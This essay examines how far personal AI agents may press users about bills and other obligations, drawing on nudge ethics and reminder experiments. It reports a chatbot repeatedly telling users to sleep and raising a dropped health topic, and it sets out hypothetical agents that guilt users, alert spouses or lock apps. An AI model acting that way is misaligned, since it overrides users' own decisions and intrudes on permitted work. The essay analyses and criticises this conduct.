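# The ethics of AI agents that pressure their own users toward obligations

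## What these agents do and the terms needed to judge them

A personal agent is an AI system that keeps working between conversations, remembers its user, and can send messages or act without being asked each time. The user is the person who receives the agent's messages, even if someone else set it up or pays for it. Companies began selling such agents widely in 2026, and people want them partly for help with things they owe to others, such as a payment or a signed form. Eventually an agent will have a user who puts off one of these obligations, which raises the ethical question of how hard the agent may push and on whose behalf. Philosophers have long argued about versions of this question, and researchers have much evidence from older tools such as text-message reminders.

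On Tuesday evening, a personal agent finds a $140 electricity bill, due on Friday, in its user's email. It finds no matching payment in her bank records and writes to her, "Your $140 electricity bill is due on Friday. Do you want to pay it now?" She answers, "Not now." The agent must then choose what to do, and staying silent is one of its choices. It could also wait until Thursday and remind her once more, ask again every hour, tell her that she is letting her family down, write to her husband, or pay the bill itself.

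The agent has no information about why she put off the bill. She may be cooking or waiting for her wages to arrive on Thursday. She may have already paid by phone, or she may think the company has overcharged her and intend to dispute the bill. "Not now" fits all of these cases, which call for different next steps.

### How an agent comes to write first

A language model does nothing until another program runs it. With an ordinary chatbot, that happens when a person types. An agent that writes first needs another trigger, usually a clock or an event. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes both. A timed task runs at a chosen hour or at intervals, as often as once an hour on paid plans. A monitoring task checks for changes and sends a notification when it finds a relevant one. An event-triggered task runs when something happens in a connected app, such as the arrival of a Gmail message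 from a particular sender. One user's event-triggered tasks can together run 30 times an hour, so the technical limits do not prevent an agent from nagging.

Once running, the agent gets the information it needs from memory and from the accounts the user connects. A "dot", OpenAI's personal agent, begins with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that users of Apple's iCloud could connect their mail and calendar from 27 October 2026. In the example, the email supplies the amount and the date, and memory might add that the user paid late in March and was annoyed about the fee.

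Sometimes a fixed rule determines whether the agent sends a message at all. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* explains that its agent, Gemini Spark, skips the phone notification for a task when the user already has that task's thread open in the web app. Other products leave more to the model. OpenAI told 9to5Mac that monitoring tasks would notify users "only when there is something worth reporting", and deciding what is worth reporting about a stranger's household takes judgement.

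After the user replies, the cycle can start again. OpenAI notes that monitoring tasks can draw on earlier runs and stop once they meet a defined end condition. The wording of that condition affects how persistent the agent is. It is easy to build an agent that stops once the user has answered, even if the answer is "not now", or one that comes back after every refusal until the electricity company has its money.

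The user may not have written the instruction, either. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finances update, which users can pause or delete. OpenAI's help page has an entry for people who wonder why they are getting the update.

### The agents of autumn 2026

OpenAI had tried the idea a year earlier with Pulse, a feature that researched topics for ChatGPT users and sent them updates. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced, "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". The reception was mixed. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) mentioned Clippy, the paperclip that used to interrupt people in Microsoft Office, and warned that "Nobody wants to be bugged by a bot." CMOtech reported that OpenAI later withdrew Pulse and moved its updates into scheduled tasks.

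Dots followed on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. When its user has given it nothing to do, a dot reads through the connected apps looking for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, drafted the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Since late October, dots have also been able to text some American subscribers unprompted, with what OpenAI calls "updates that may be relevant for you".

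On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill among its everyday uses, which is similar to the example above. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that she had been sceptical of such agents. She set up a dot, typed nothing further, and was "honestly amazed" by the notifications she began to receive about things it had flagged. She also reports a new activity view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect their dots.

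Google offers similar features. Gemini Spark can send its user a list of critical deadlines found in Gmail or check credit card bills every month for hidden fees, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Spark is an agentic AI assistant*. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) was aimed at Australian parents who never want to miss a school permission slip deadline. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* advertises scheduled and conditional tasks that are free to adults in six countries and can't access mail or calendar until the user turns that access on.

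People with some technical skill can run their own agent. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source programs that work continuously on a user's computer or a rented one, with access to email and calendar. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru who is building an OpenClaw module called Pantry Brain, which tracks the expiry dates of his groceries and reminds him to eat them in time.

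Often the agent does the chore itself. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a mother of twins in San Francisco whose agent, Fo, from the company Wajo, returns her online purchases and booked her an appointment with her electric company. Fo did not have to pressure her to do anything. Pressure becomes an issue when the agent cannot finish the job alone, either because it needs the user's approval or because only the user can do the task, such as taking a pill or appearing in court.

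Most of these accounts come from sellers or pleased early adopters. They show that agents now write to people unasked, but they are poor evidence of how people feel about it after many messages.

### The ladder of pressure

A reminder is a message that brings an obligation or a plan back to mind and adds no penalty or emotional appeal. Pressure is anything that makes not complying more unpleasant or more costly. Escalation is a step from a milder form of pressure to a stronger one. Applied to the electricity bill, the steps look like this:

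| Rung | What the agent does | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reminds once | "Your $140 electricity bill is due on Friday." |
| 2 | Repeats the reminder, having had no answer | "Your $140 electricity bill is due tomorrow." |
| 3 | Repeats it after a refusal | "You said 'not now' an hour ago. The electricity bill is still unpaid. Will you pay it now?" |
| 4 | Appeals to guilt | "You said you would stop doing this. Your family counts on you to keep the lights on." |
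| 5 | Tells another person | To her husband: "Your wife has put off the electricity bill twice. Could you talk to her?" |
| 6 | Imposes a penalty | "The bill is overdue. I have locked your streaming apps until you pay it." |

Pressure starts at the third rung. The wording may be almost the same as at the second, but by then the user has answered. Her answer, "not now", makes it harder to say where pressure begins, because it puts the matter off without refusing it. An agent that sends one more message on Thursday, while she can still avoid the late fee, respects that answer, but an agent that writes again an hour later treats it as an obstacle. If she had written "stop telling me about this bill", the Thursday message would be pressure too.

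The upper rungs of the ladder are only roughly ordered. Many people would rather lose their streaming apps for an evening than have an agent write to their spouse, who cannot unlearn what the agent said. Threatening to take one of these steps is itself pressure, even if the agent never takes it. A step's height on the ladder doesn't determine whether it is wrong, since some people ask for penalties.

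The uses that OpenAI and Google advertise are reminders and offers of help, well below the third rung. Going higher would take only ordinary means, though. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes notices sent to a linked parent in limited situations. These notices are meant to keep teenagers safe, not to enforce a debt or chore, and either side can unlink the accounts. Still, they are a working example of a chatbot's maker alerting someone other than the user. To impose penalties, an agent needs only control over something its user values, and people are now connecting their agents to their money and calendars.

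### Nudge, paternalism, autonomy, manipulation

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or significantly changing people's incentives. For example, an agent's message might show a large "Pay now" button above a small "Later" link. A plain reminder usually counts as a nudge too. People disagree about when nudging is respectful.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's judgement, or replacing it with one's own, for that person's good and without their consent. An agent that quietly pays its user's $140 electricity bill to spare her a late fee acts paternalistically, even though it hasn't pressured her. If it pays because the electricity company has an arrangement with the agent's maker, the act isn't paternalistic, because it isn't done for her good, though it may well be worse.

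Autonomy is a person's capacity, and right, to run her own life by reasons and values she accepts. An agent can support the capacity without respecting the right. Reminding her about a bill supports her capacity, because forgetting a bill is seldom a choice, but the agent intrudes on her right if it keeps messaging her every hour after she has answered.

Manipulation is influence that is neither honest persuasion nor outright force. Suppose an agent hints to its user that her electricity will be cut off on Saturday over an unpaid bill, when the company would wait two months. The hint doesn't force her to pay, but it doesn't give her a good reason to pay by Saturday either. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, which matters most for messages that are true but play on guilt or affection. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026)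 report on a workshop of thirty experts. They want manipulation to count as a breach that someone must answer for, even when the agent completes its task and no security rule has failed.

### Obligations and plans

An obligation is something the user owes to another person, such as a promise, under a contract, such as a job, or by law, such as answering a summons. A plan is something she has settled only with herself, such as going to the gym on Wednesdays. They differ in who can cancel them. If she tells the agent to forget about the gym, the plan may be over, and an agent that carries on is holding her to something that no longer exists. If she tells it to forget about the electricity bill, she still owes $140, and only the company can let her off.

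An agent is not automatically justified in pushing harder over obligations than over personal plans. The debt gives the company a claim on her, but whether an agent working for her should enforce that claim is a separate question. Still, somebody else is worse off when she fails to meet an obligation, which is rarely true when she misses a gym session. A plan to go to the gym can also become an obligation, for example once she has promised to meet a friend there on Wednesday, and the agent may have no record of the promise.

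### Five questions

The example leaves out important details about who set the agent up and who profits from prompt payment. Answering five questions would supply these details, and the same questions apply equally to an employer's scheduling assistant or a court's text messages.

1. Who asked for the pressure? It could be the user herself, last January, after one late fee too many. It could be her husband, or the agent's maker through a default setting. It could also be an operator, meaning a business or person that sets up an AI system for others to use and gives it standing instructions.
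2. Who gains if she complies? She avoids a late fee, and the electricity company gets its money on time. The company is a third party, someone other than the user and the agent's maker who benefits when she does as the agent asks. Whether the agent should give any weight to a third party's interest is in dispute.
3. What means does the agent use? The ladder gives a first answer. Truth is a separate matter, because a false deadline can appear in the gentlest reminder.
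4. Can the user stop it? A pause button helps if she knows about it and pressing it costs her nothing. It helps less if her employer would see that she had pressed it.
5. Who learns of a refusal? "Not now" may stay between the user and her agent. It may also reach a husband who shares the account or a manager with access to the logs, and then her answer has consequences that she may not have had in mind when she typed it.

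## Reminders to save and to give, and what each extra one costs

The mildest thing an agent can do about an unpaid bill is mention it. Economists have tested reminders like this, usually called nudges, on savers, donors and gas customers, and a few have also measured how much people dislike getting them. Their results help with the questions of whether a reminder respects its recipient and how many reminders are too many.

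### Better off by whose judgement?

*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the best-known defence of nudging. It argues that institutions may steer people's choices so long as the steering makes them "better off, as judged by themselves". By that standard, an official who thinks everybody should save more can justify nudging them only if the savers agree that it makes them better off.

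Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets to take his medicines. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad to get them. This is hard to object to, because Luke already wants to take the medicines and forgetting isn't a decision, so the doctor overrides nothing. Luke can still choose not to take the pills after reading the text. Sunstein compares such help to a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would but goes where the driver wants. He readily calls this paternalism, of means but not of ends. That is looser than the usual sense of the word, since the driver asked for directions.

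The test is also fairly easy to apply to people who know they have trouble with self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had such trouble. The test is much harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines a woman named Mary who is enrolled in a cheap health plan and likes it, but who would have liked the expensive plan just as much if she had been enrolled in that one. She would call herself better off with either plan, and Sunstein accepts that the test can't be used to choose between them.

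Suppose an agent messages its user every hour until she pays her electricity bill, and she later thanks it. Her thanks are weak evidence that the agent did right, because she might have been just as content if it had left her alone and she had paid on her own. What she wanted when it was sending the reminders is better evidence.

The economist Robert Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of the test, and that their book would have persuaded fewer readers if they had kept to either. On one reading, the test covers people who admit to a self-control problem, and Sugden thinks few people do. On the other, it covers everybody who has a hidden preference that they would act on if they made no mistakes, so somebody has to work out what that preference is. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, which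 Sugden co-wrote, criticises the picture behind this second reading, in which a perfectly rational person sits inside an error-prone shell. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that behavioural economists have found no stable ranking of options inside people's heads, so there may be none for the nudger to consult.

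This objection is more serious for a government than for a personal agent. A government that redesigns a pension form can't interview everyone who will fill it in, but an agent has one user and can ask her what she wants. The objection becomes serious again if the agent guesses instead of asking. If it infers from one late fee that its user "really" wants to be hounded, it has made up a hidden preference and attributed it to her.

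### Does repetition exploit a weakness?

Hausman had raised another objection with Brynn Welch in a 2010 paper, *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, arguing that many nudges work by using flaws in people's decision-making. Automatic pension enrolment, for instance, works because people put off opting out, just as they had put off enrolling. Hausman and Welch thought that someone could keep all her options and still lose some control over her choice, because somebody else was using those flaws to influence it.

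Sunstein replies in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve freedom of choice and therefore people's capacity for agency. He adds that many nudges strengthen that capacity, because after a warning or a reminder "people are in a better position to choose their own way".

This is a convincing defence of a single reminder. A reminder makes up for bad memory without exploiting it. The message "Your $140 electricity bill is due on Friday" would have no effect on a user with a perfect memory, because she would already have the bill in mind. So any effect it has on ordinary people comes from bringing back something they had forgotten.

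The tenth message fails this check. It could well move a user who remembers everything, because paying is the quickest way to make the messages stop. It may sometimes exploit a flaw, in Hausman and Welch's sense, if the agent counts on her being tired or easily made to feel guilty. But giving in to a nuisance can be rational, and then the agent is better described as imposing a small burden on her for not paying. Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", so by their definition the tenth message is no longer a nudge. Sunstein's reply doesn't protect it either. The user can still refuse to pay after ten messages, just as she could after one, so keeping her options open can't be enough to make a message respectful.

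A second reminder to someone who never answered still mostly helps her remember, since she may have missed the first. Repeated reminders gradually turn into pressure, and the experiments give some idea of how quickly.

### What reminders do for savers

*Getting to the Top of Mind* (Karlan, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) begins with a model of forgetting. In the model, a person foresees her everyday spending perfectly, but each large future expense, such as school fees or a car registration, comes to mind only with probability θ, which a reminder raises. If θ is one half and ten such expenses lie ahead, she plans for five on average.

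Suppose she earns $1,000 a month and faces a $300 expense in each of three months. If she foresees all three, she can live on $700 a month throughout. If she overlooks one, she expects to pay only $600 in total, so she lives on $800 in the first month and borrows $100. When the overlooked expense arrives, she must either go without what it would have paid for or live on $650 a month for the next two months. She has overspent without any weakness of will. Someone who overspends out of impatience already knows about the school fees, so in the standard models of self-control a reminder shouldn't help her.

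Karlan and colleagues tested this with banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines. All the customers had recently opened an account for reaching a savings target, and in the Philippines they couldn't withdraw the money until they reached it. The banks sent monthly reminders to randomly chosen customers, by letter in Peru and by text message elsewhere. Customers who got reminders saved about 6% more at the bank, although this result falls just short of conventional statistical significance. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to reach their target, on a base of 55% according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit.

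In Peru, letters raised balances by 16% when they mentioned what the customer was saving for, and had no effect otherwise. The bank also gave some customers a photograph of their goal, or a jigsaw puzzle of it with one piece for each deposit. Neither gift helped. Unlike the letters, the gifts didn't come just before a deposit was due.

The most useful result for agents concerns repeated reminders. In Peru and the Philippines, some customers who missed a deposit got an extra reminder. The published version of *Getting to the Top of the Mind* (Karlan et al., 2016) reports no evidence that these late messages added to the effect of the regular ones. That doesn't prove they had no effect, but a second message doesn't seem to have helped people who had ignored one about their own savings target.

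All of these people had volunteered to save, so they resemble a user who sets up her own agent more than one whose employer sets it up for her. The researchers also couldn't see the rest of each household's finances. A customer might have moved money from somewhere else or borrowed to replace what she saved, and Karlan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reminders left anyone better off.

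Debts are closer to the electricity bill, and the evidence on repayment reminders is mixed. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that texts have made borrowers repay more punctually. But J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a trial with small lenders in the Philippines in which reminders didn't raise repayment on average. *A Personal Touch* (2016), by Zinman and co-authors, found that the messages reliably worked only if they included the loan officer's name and the officer had served the borrower before. Those borrowers were presumably no more likely than the others to have forgotten the loan. The researchers suggest that they felt personally obliged to the officer. If the researchers are right, adding a name can turn a reminder into mild social pressure.

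### What they cost donors

The savings trials show what reminders achieve, but not how people feel about receiving them. The best evidence on that comes from charities, because donors who dislike the reminders can leave.

*The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) reports an experiment with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity. In May 2013 the charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for a gift within ten days, and a week later it sent a reminder to a randomly chosen half of them. Of those reminded, 46 gave, compared with 30 of the others (p = 0.066). But 318 of those reminded unsubscribed, compared with 186 of the others. The reminder therefore brought in 16 more gifts and led 132 more people to unsubscribe, about eight for every extra gift.

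Some of this may happen simply because two emails offer two chances to click "unsubscribe", but a second experiment suggests that some people also left to avoid future emails. In 2015 the charity sent over 43,000 donors an email that differed between groups by one sentence. Among those who read that the charity wrote about once a month, 71 unsubscribed, compared with 44 in an equally large group who read that they would get only one email in the next three months. The number of gifts hardly differed.

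In both experiments, most gifts also came on the day of an email or the day after, and giving did not surge as the deadline approached. To be effective, an agent's reminder should therefore arrive when the user can act on it.

Damgaard and Gravert put the trade-off into a simple model. Without a message, a donor remembers the charity with probability θ. With a message she always remembers, but the message costs her some annoyance, which they write as Λ. If giving is worth *d* to her, she can expect θ*d* without the message and *d* − Λ with it. The message helps her only if

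(1 − θ)*d* > Λ

In words, the chance that she would have forgotten, times what remembering is worth to her, has to exceed the annoyance. For someone who was never going to give, *d* is zero and the message only annoys her.

Damgaard and Gravert fitted the model to the charity's records and estimated the annoyance at $2.35 per message. So few people gave that the average donor was worse off for being reminded. The charity gained only 18 cents per person after subtracting the future gifts it lost from people who left. In the published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) conclude that ignoring such costs overstates the benefit to donors tenfold. The $2.35 deserves some caution because no donor put a dollar figure on the annoyance, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including that nobody remembers the charity without a message and that every message is equally annoying.

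### Saying no at the door

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied door-to-door fundraising, which is harder to ignore than an email. Their fundraisers approached 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few people knew. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on their door a day earlier that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers included a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick.

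The plain flyer cut the share who opened the door by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. If people like giving, a flyer should instead make them more likely to be at home. The box also reduced the share who gave, by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. Nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household posted a cheque or gave online, although either would have let people give without having to chat.

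DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing the fundraiser in person cost people the equivalent of about $3.75 when the request was for the hospital and $1.44 when it was for the unfamiliar charity. Half of those who gave would rather have avoided the encounter. On average, a visit left a household worse off by $1.10 for the hospital, which people liked better, and by 44 cents for the other charity. It is harder to refuse a cause you think is good, which should worry anyone who designs an agent to be likeable.

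In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers expect similar results for other high-pressure appeals, such as phone campaigns, and weaker ones for letters. An agent's message falls somewhere between the two. Nobody is standing on the doorstep, but the user is expected to answer a question like "Do you want to pay it now?", and the agent will remember what she says. She also can't avoid the request by being out, as she could with a doorstep visit. The Chicago researchers favour giving people an easy way to opt out, and that advice applies well to agents.

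### What people would pay

Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler asked people to put a price on a nudge. They studied Home Energy Reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and offer tips for saving. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a gas company in New York State sent up to four of these letters over a winter to about half of 19,929 households. It then offered the recipients real choices, such as a $10 cheque or a $9 cheque plus four more letters. Anybody who chose the second option valued the letters at a dollar or more. Other choices let recipients give up money to stop the letters.

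On average, households would pay about $2.80 for another year of letters. One in five would pay at least $9, while 34% preferred not to get them even for free. Reminding people that the letters compared them with their neighbours lowered the amount they would pay by 69 cents. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the letters made them feel guilty or pressured.

The letters had a net benefit of 77 cents per household. But households gave up about $2.10 worth of money, time, comfort and peace of mind to save energy, and the usual evaluations leave this out. Allcott and Kessler calculate in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019) that such evaluations overstate the gain by a factor of 3.7.

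In an earlier draft, Allcott and Kessler (2016) distinguish a nudge that gives people information from one that works as a "moral tax" by making them feel bad about each unit of gas they burn. Both can reduce gas use by the same amount, but the information saves people money they didn't mean to spend, while the moral tax makes them feel guilty and, unlike an ordinary tax, raises no revenue. So an agent's maker can't tell from the number of bills paid on time whether its messages are helping people or just making them miserable enough to pay.

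Since people differ so much, Allcott and Kessler recommend choosing who gets the letters, and estimate that good targeting would double the gains. Targeting should be easier for a personal agent than for a gas company, because the agent can detect, for example, that its user always pays within an hour of the first reminder and never answers the second.

### How the effect fades, and how large it is

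HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, is one of the clearest examples of messages losing their effect. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues (2019) gave it to 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion, which let the researchers compare the same person's steps with and without one. At first, a suggestion raised steps in the next half hour by 66%, but the effect shrank and averaged 14% over the six weeks. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* describes a similar trial with 93 people in a student population. A text message initially added 729 steps a day, and this effect also declined.

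Users may not tune out reminders to walk more and reminders to pay a bill at the same rate, since walking more is a plan and paying a bill is an obligation. A user who has stopped noticing walking suggestions could still notice a bill reminder. But if both come from the same agent in the same tone, she may get used to swiping away the suggestions and swipe away the bill reminder too.

Researchers disagree sharply about how large the effects of nudges are in general. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for such an inexpensive intervention. Reminders belonged to the category with the weakest effect, 0.28. Mertens and colleagues also noticed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers to leave failures unpublished. Maximilian Maier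 and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias and got an average of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the problem by obtaining the full records, including unpublished trials, of two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies in the United States. Across 126 trials on 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to publication bias.

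The nudge units' figure is the most trustworthy estimate for a typical government letter because it includes the failures. It is above zero, so Maier's average is probably too low for this kind of work. Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues (2022) argued that nobody should expect interventions as different as pension defaults and text messages to have the same effect size, and Maier's team agreed that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't. This evidence makes the 3 points that Karlan and colleagues found for savings reminders look believable, and gives reason to doubt a company that promises its agent's reminders will transform people's finances.

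### When the agent should stop

These findings suggest a way to decide how many reminders to send. Suppose a user will owe a $40 late fee if she misses the due date. The first reminder raises her chance of paying on time by 20 percentage points. If she still hasn't paid, a second raises it by 6 points, and if that fails too, a third raises it by 2. Each message annoys her as much as losing $1 would. The numbers are invented, but the decline follows the pattern in the trials.

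| Reminder | Rise in chance of paying on time | Expected saving on the fee | Annoyance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 points | $8.00 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| Second | 6 points | $2.40 | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| Third | 2 points | $0.80 | $1.00 | −$0.20 |

The agent should stop after two reminders. More generally, another reminder is worth sending only if it raises her chance of paying by more than the annoyance divided by the late fee, here 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points. The charity model has the same condition, with the pleasure of giving in place of the late fee.

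The answer is sensitive to the numbers. At Damgaard and Gravert's $2.35 per message, the second reminder gains her 5 cents. If the first reminder had only the nudge units' average effect of 1.4 points, it would save her 56 cents and wouldn't be worth sending. Much therefore depends on the agent being right that the user has forgotten. The comparison with the nudge units is a little unfair to the agent, though, because the agent has seen the bill, whereas a government mails thousands of people who have no use for the letter.

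Sometimes the agent will remind her after she has already paid, perhaps by phone. That reminder costs her a dollar and saves her nothing. If half of the users who get a second reminder have already paid, the average gain from that reminder falls from $1.40 to 20 cents. An agent that can't see all of its users' payments should send fewer reminders, or first ask whether they have paid.

The table also leaves out the effect of each message on later ones. In the Danish trial, one extra email raised the share of people who unsubscribed by about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose a second reminder raises the chance that a user mutes her agent for good by the same amount, and that the agent's future reminders are worth $100 to her. The expected loss is $1.50, which is more than the $1.40 gain. Annoyance probably also grows with repetition and with the number of other things the agent has written about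 that day. A company that tests each type of message separately could therefore approve twenty types that together make the agent unbearable to use.

The calculation also omits two ethical considerations. It counts only the user's own gains, although the electricity company also benefits when she pays, and it leaves out what she has said about the reminders. If the late fee were $400, a third reminder would be worth $8.00 to her and cost $1.00. Under the table's method, the agent should send it even if she had answered the second with "stop telling me about this bill". One could enter a refusal as a higher annoyance cost, say $5, but a large enough fee would still outweigh it. Her request is a decision about her own affairs, and an agent that respects it needs a rule that stops the reminders however large the fee is.

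## A chatbot that kept telling people to go to bed

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it kept telling them to go to sleep. They hadn't asked it to. They also didn't owe sleep to a creditor or spouse, as a customer might owe an electricity company $140, so the only possible justification for the pressure was their own good.

### What users reported

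Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of reports on Reddit, some months old. Some of Claude's messages were as mild as "get some rest". One user got the reply "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Another wrote that Claude often did this "at like 8:30 in the morning" and suggested carrying on in the morning.

PCWorld (2026) described a late-night coding session that Claude tried to end, saying "it's late" and "your work will be better after some sleep." The user complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" by a tool they needed for work, and others replied with similar stories. PCWorld's writer had never received such a message. People who saw one and didn't mind had little reason to post about it, so the reports can't show how common the messages were.

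### Why it happened

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that the habit was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. His post did not explain the cause. Users and outside experts offered several guesses, and the differences between them matter ethically.

Some users thought Anthropic had built in the messages to protect people's wellbeing, which would be ordinary paternalism by a company towards its adult customers. Others suspected that Anthropic wanted people to log off to save computing power. In that case, the concern for their sleep would have been a manipulative cover for the company's own interest. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both explanations unlikely, because Claude isn't given information about how much a person has been using it and because Anthropic had just arranged to get much more computing capacity. The second reason is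 rather weak, since a company that buys more capacity may still be short of it.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating what people write in similar situations in its training data. If so, there was no motive behind the messages. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI lab, said the cause could instead be a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation) or the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. As a conversation approaches that limit, the model may start producing closing phrases such as "good night". Derikiants said that only further research by Anthropic could settle the cause.

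Claude may have told people to go to bed at the wrong hours for a separate reason, though this is also a guess. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) notes that a later Claude prompt has a single placeholder for the current date and time. If the app fills it in only once, or uses the wrong time zone, Claude could mistake morning for the previous night.

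### Did later models stop?

There is no good public evidence on whether the habit has stopped. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list five launches of new models between McAllister's post and 1 September, but no fix for the sleep messages. Release notes seldom mention small changes in a model's manner, though, so the habit may have stopped without an announcement.

The 9 November version of the system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has no line about sleep or breaks. It instructs Claude to treat the user as "a capable adult" unless it suspects that she is a minor, and to respect her ability to make informed decisions. It also instructs Claude to care consistently for her "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation". That instruction appears in a passage about mental health, but a model that applied it too broadly could easily start telling people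 to go to bed.

An earlier prompt contained something closer to a reason for sending people away. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the instructions for the models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under the Fable 5 instructions, Claude was to avoid fostering over-reliance and never encourage anyone to keep talking to it. Anthropic deleted both rules for Fable 5.1 in September. Breunig wonders whether they had caused conversations to end abruptly or, less charitably, had reduced use of the product. He doesn't connect the rules with the sleep messages, and Fable 5 came out after the complaints began. As Willison points out, parts of Claude's instructions remain unpublished, so the absence of a sleep instruction from the published prompt doesn't rule out a hidden one.

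Since 9 July, Anthropic has offered an opt-in version of the feature that lets users set break reminders and quiet hours. A user who asks Claude to send her to bed at eleven is in a very different position from one who gets the message without asking for it.

### The health remark

In June 2026, a user complained that Claude kept raising an old remark about health after being told to stop, which is a clearer refusal than "not now".

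Memory can make this sort of pressure worse. A friend who hears about a bad back in March has probably forgotten it by June, whereas a chatbot that has saved the remark can bring it up whenever the user mentions a chair. If the chatbot saves the remark but not the user's request to drop the subject, it will start again in the next conversation, and the user will have to object each time.

Anthropic changed how Claude's memory works that summer. Users have been able to edit or delete individual items, and since 25 August Claude has left health out of its memory unless they opt in. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a good reason to opt in, which is that Claude can then account for a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes. But someone who opts in for that reason still needs Claude to use this information only when it is relevant, and to drop the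 subject when she asks.

### Tsai on advice and distrust

"Your work will be better after some sleep" is true of most people at midnight. A chatbot that says this gives the user a reason to go to bed and leaves her free to ignore it. Philosophers have often treated giving someone reasons as the opposite of paternalism, because it appeals to her judgement instead of bypassing it.

George Tsai disagrees in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). He argues that even honest, rational advice can be paternalistic when it meets three conditions. The adviser gives it because he distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on her own good, the advice conveys that distrust to her, and it intrudes on her thinking by coming before she has had the chance to work through the reasons herself. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her job, and her brother sends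 her a list of the risks before she has asked for anyone's opinion. Even if every item is correct, she could fairly resent the suggestion that she wouldn't have thought of the risks herself, and he has taken over some of the thinking that was hers to do.

The first condition is hard to apply to Claude. If Liphardt is right, the sleep messages don't come from distrust, so they may not be paternalistic on Tsai's full account. The second condition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the model, because a message can convey that its reader can't look after herself even if the model is only repeating old forum posts. A developer that knows about the effect and leaves it in place is also responsible for it, whatever first caused it.

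### Groll on whose decision it is

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll argues that doing what someone wants for her own good isn't always enough to respect her wishes, even if you do it because she wants it.

Imagine that a user tells two chatbots, "Stop telling me to sleep," and both stop. The first stops because it estimates that another message would annoy her and keep her up even longer. It weighs her wish along with her health and mood, and tonight her wish happens to count the most. In Groll's terms, it treats her will as "substantively decisive". The second chatbot treats her will as "structurally decisive". It stops because the decision is hers, and once she has made it, the chatbot no longer weighs what would be best for her.

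Both chatbots go quiet, so she can't tell them apart that night. But when the stakes are higher, such as when she has a job interview in the morning, the first chatbot recalculates and may start again, while the second stays quiet. The earlier calculation of how many reminders to send has the same flaw as the first chatbot.

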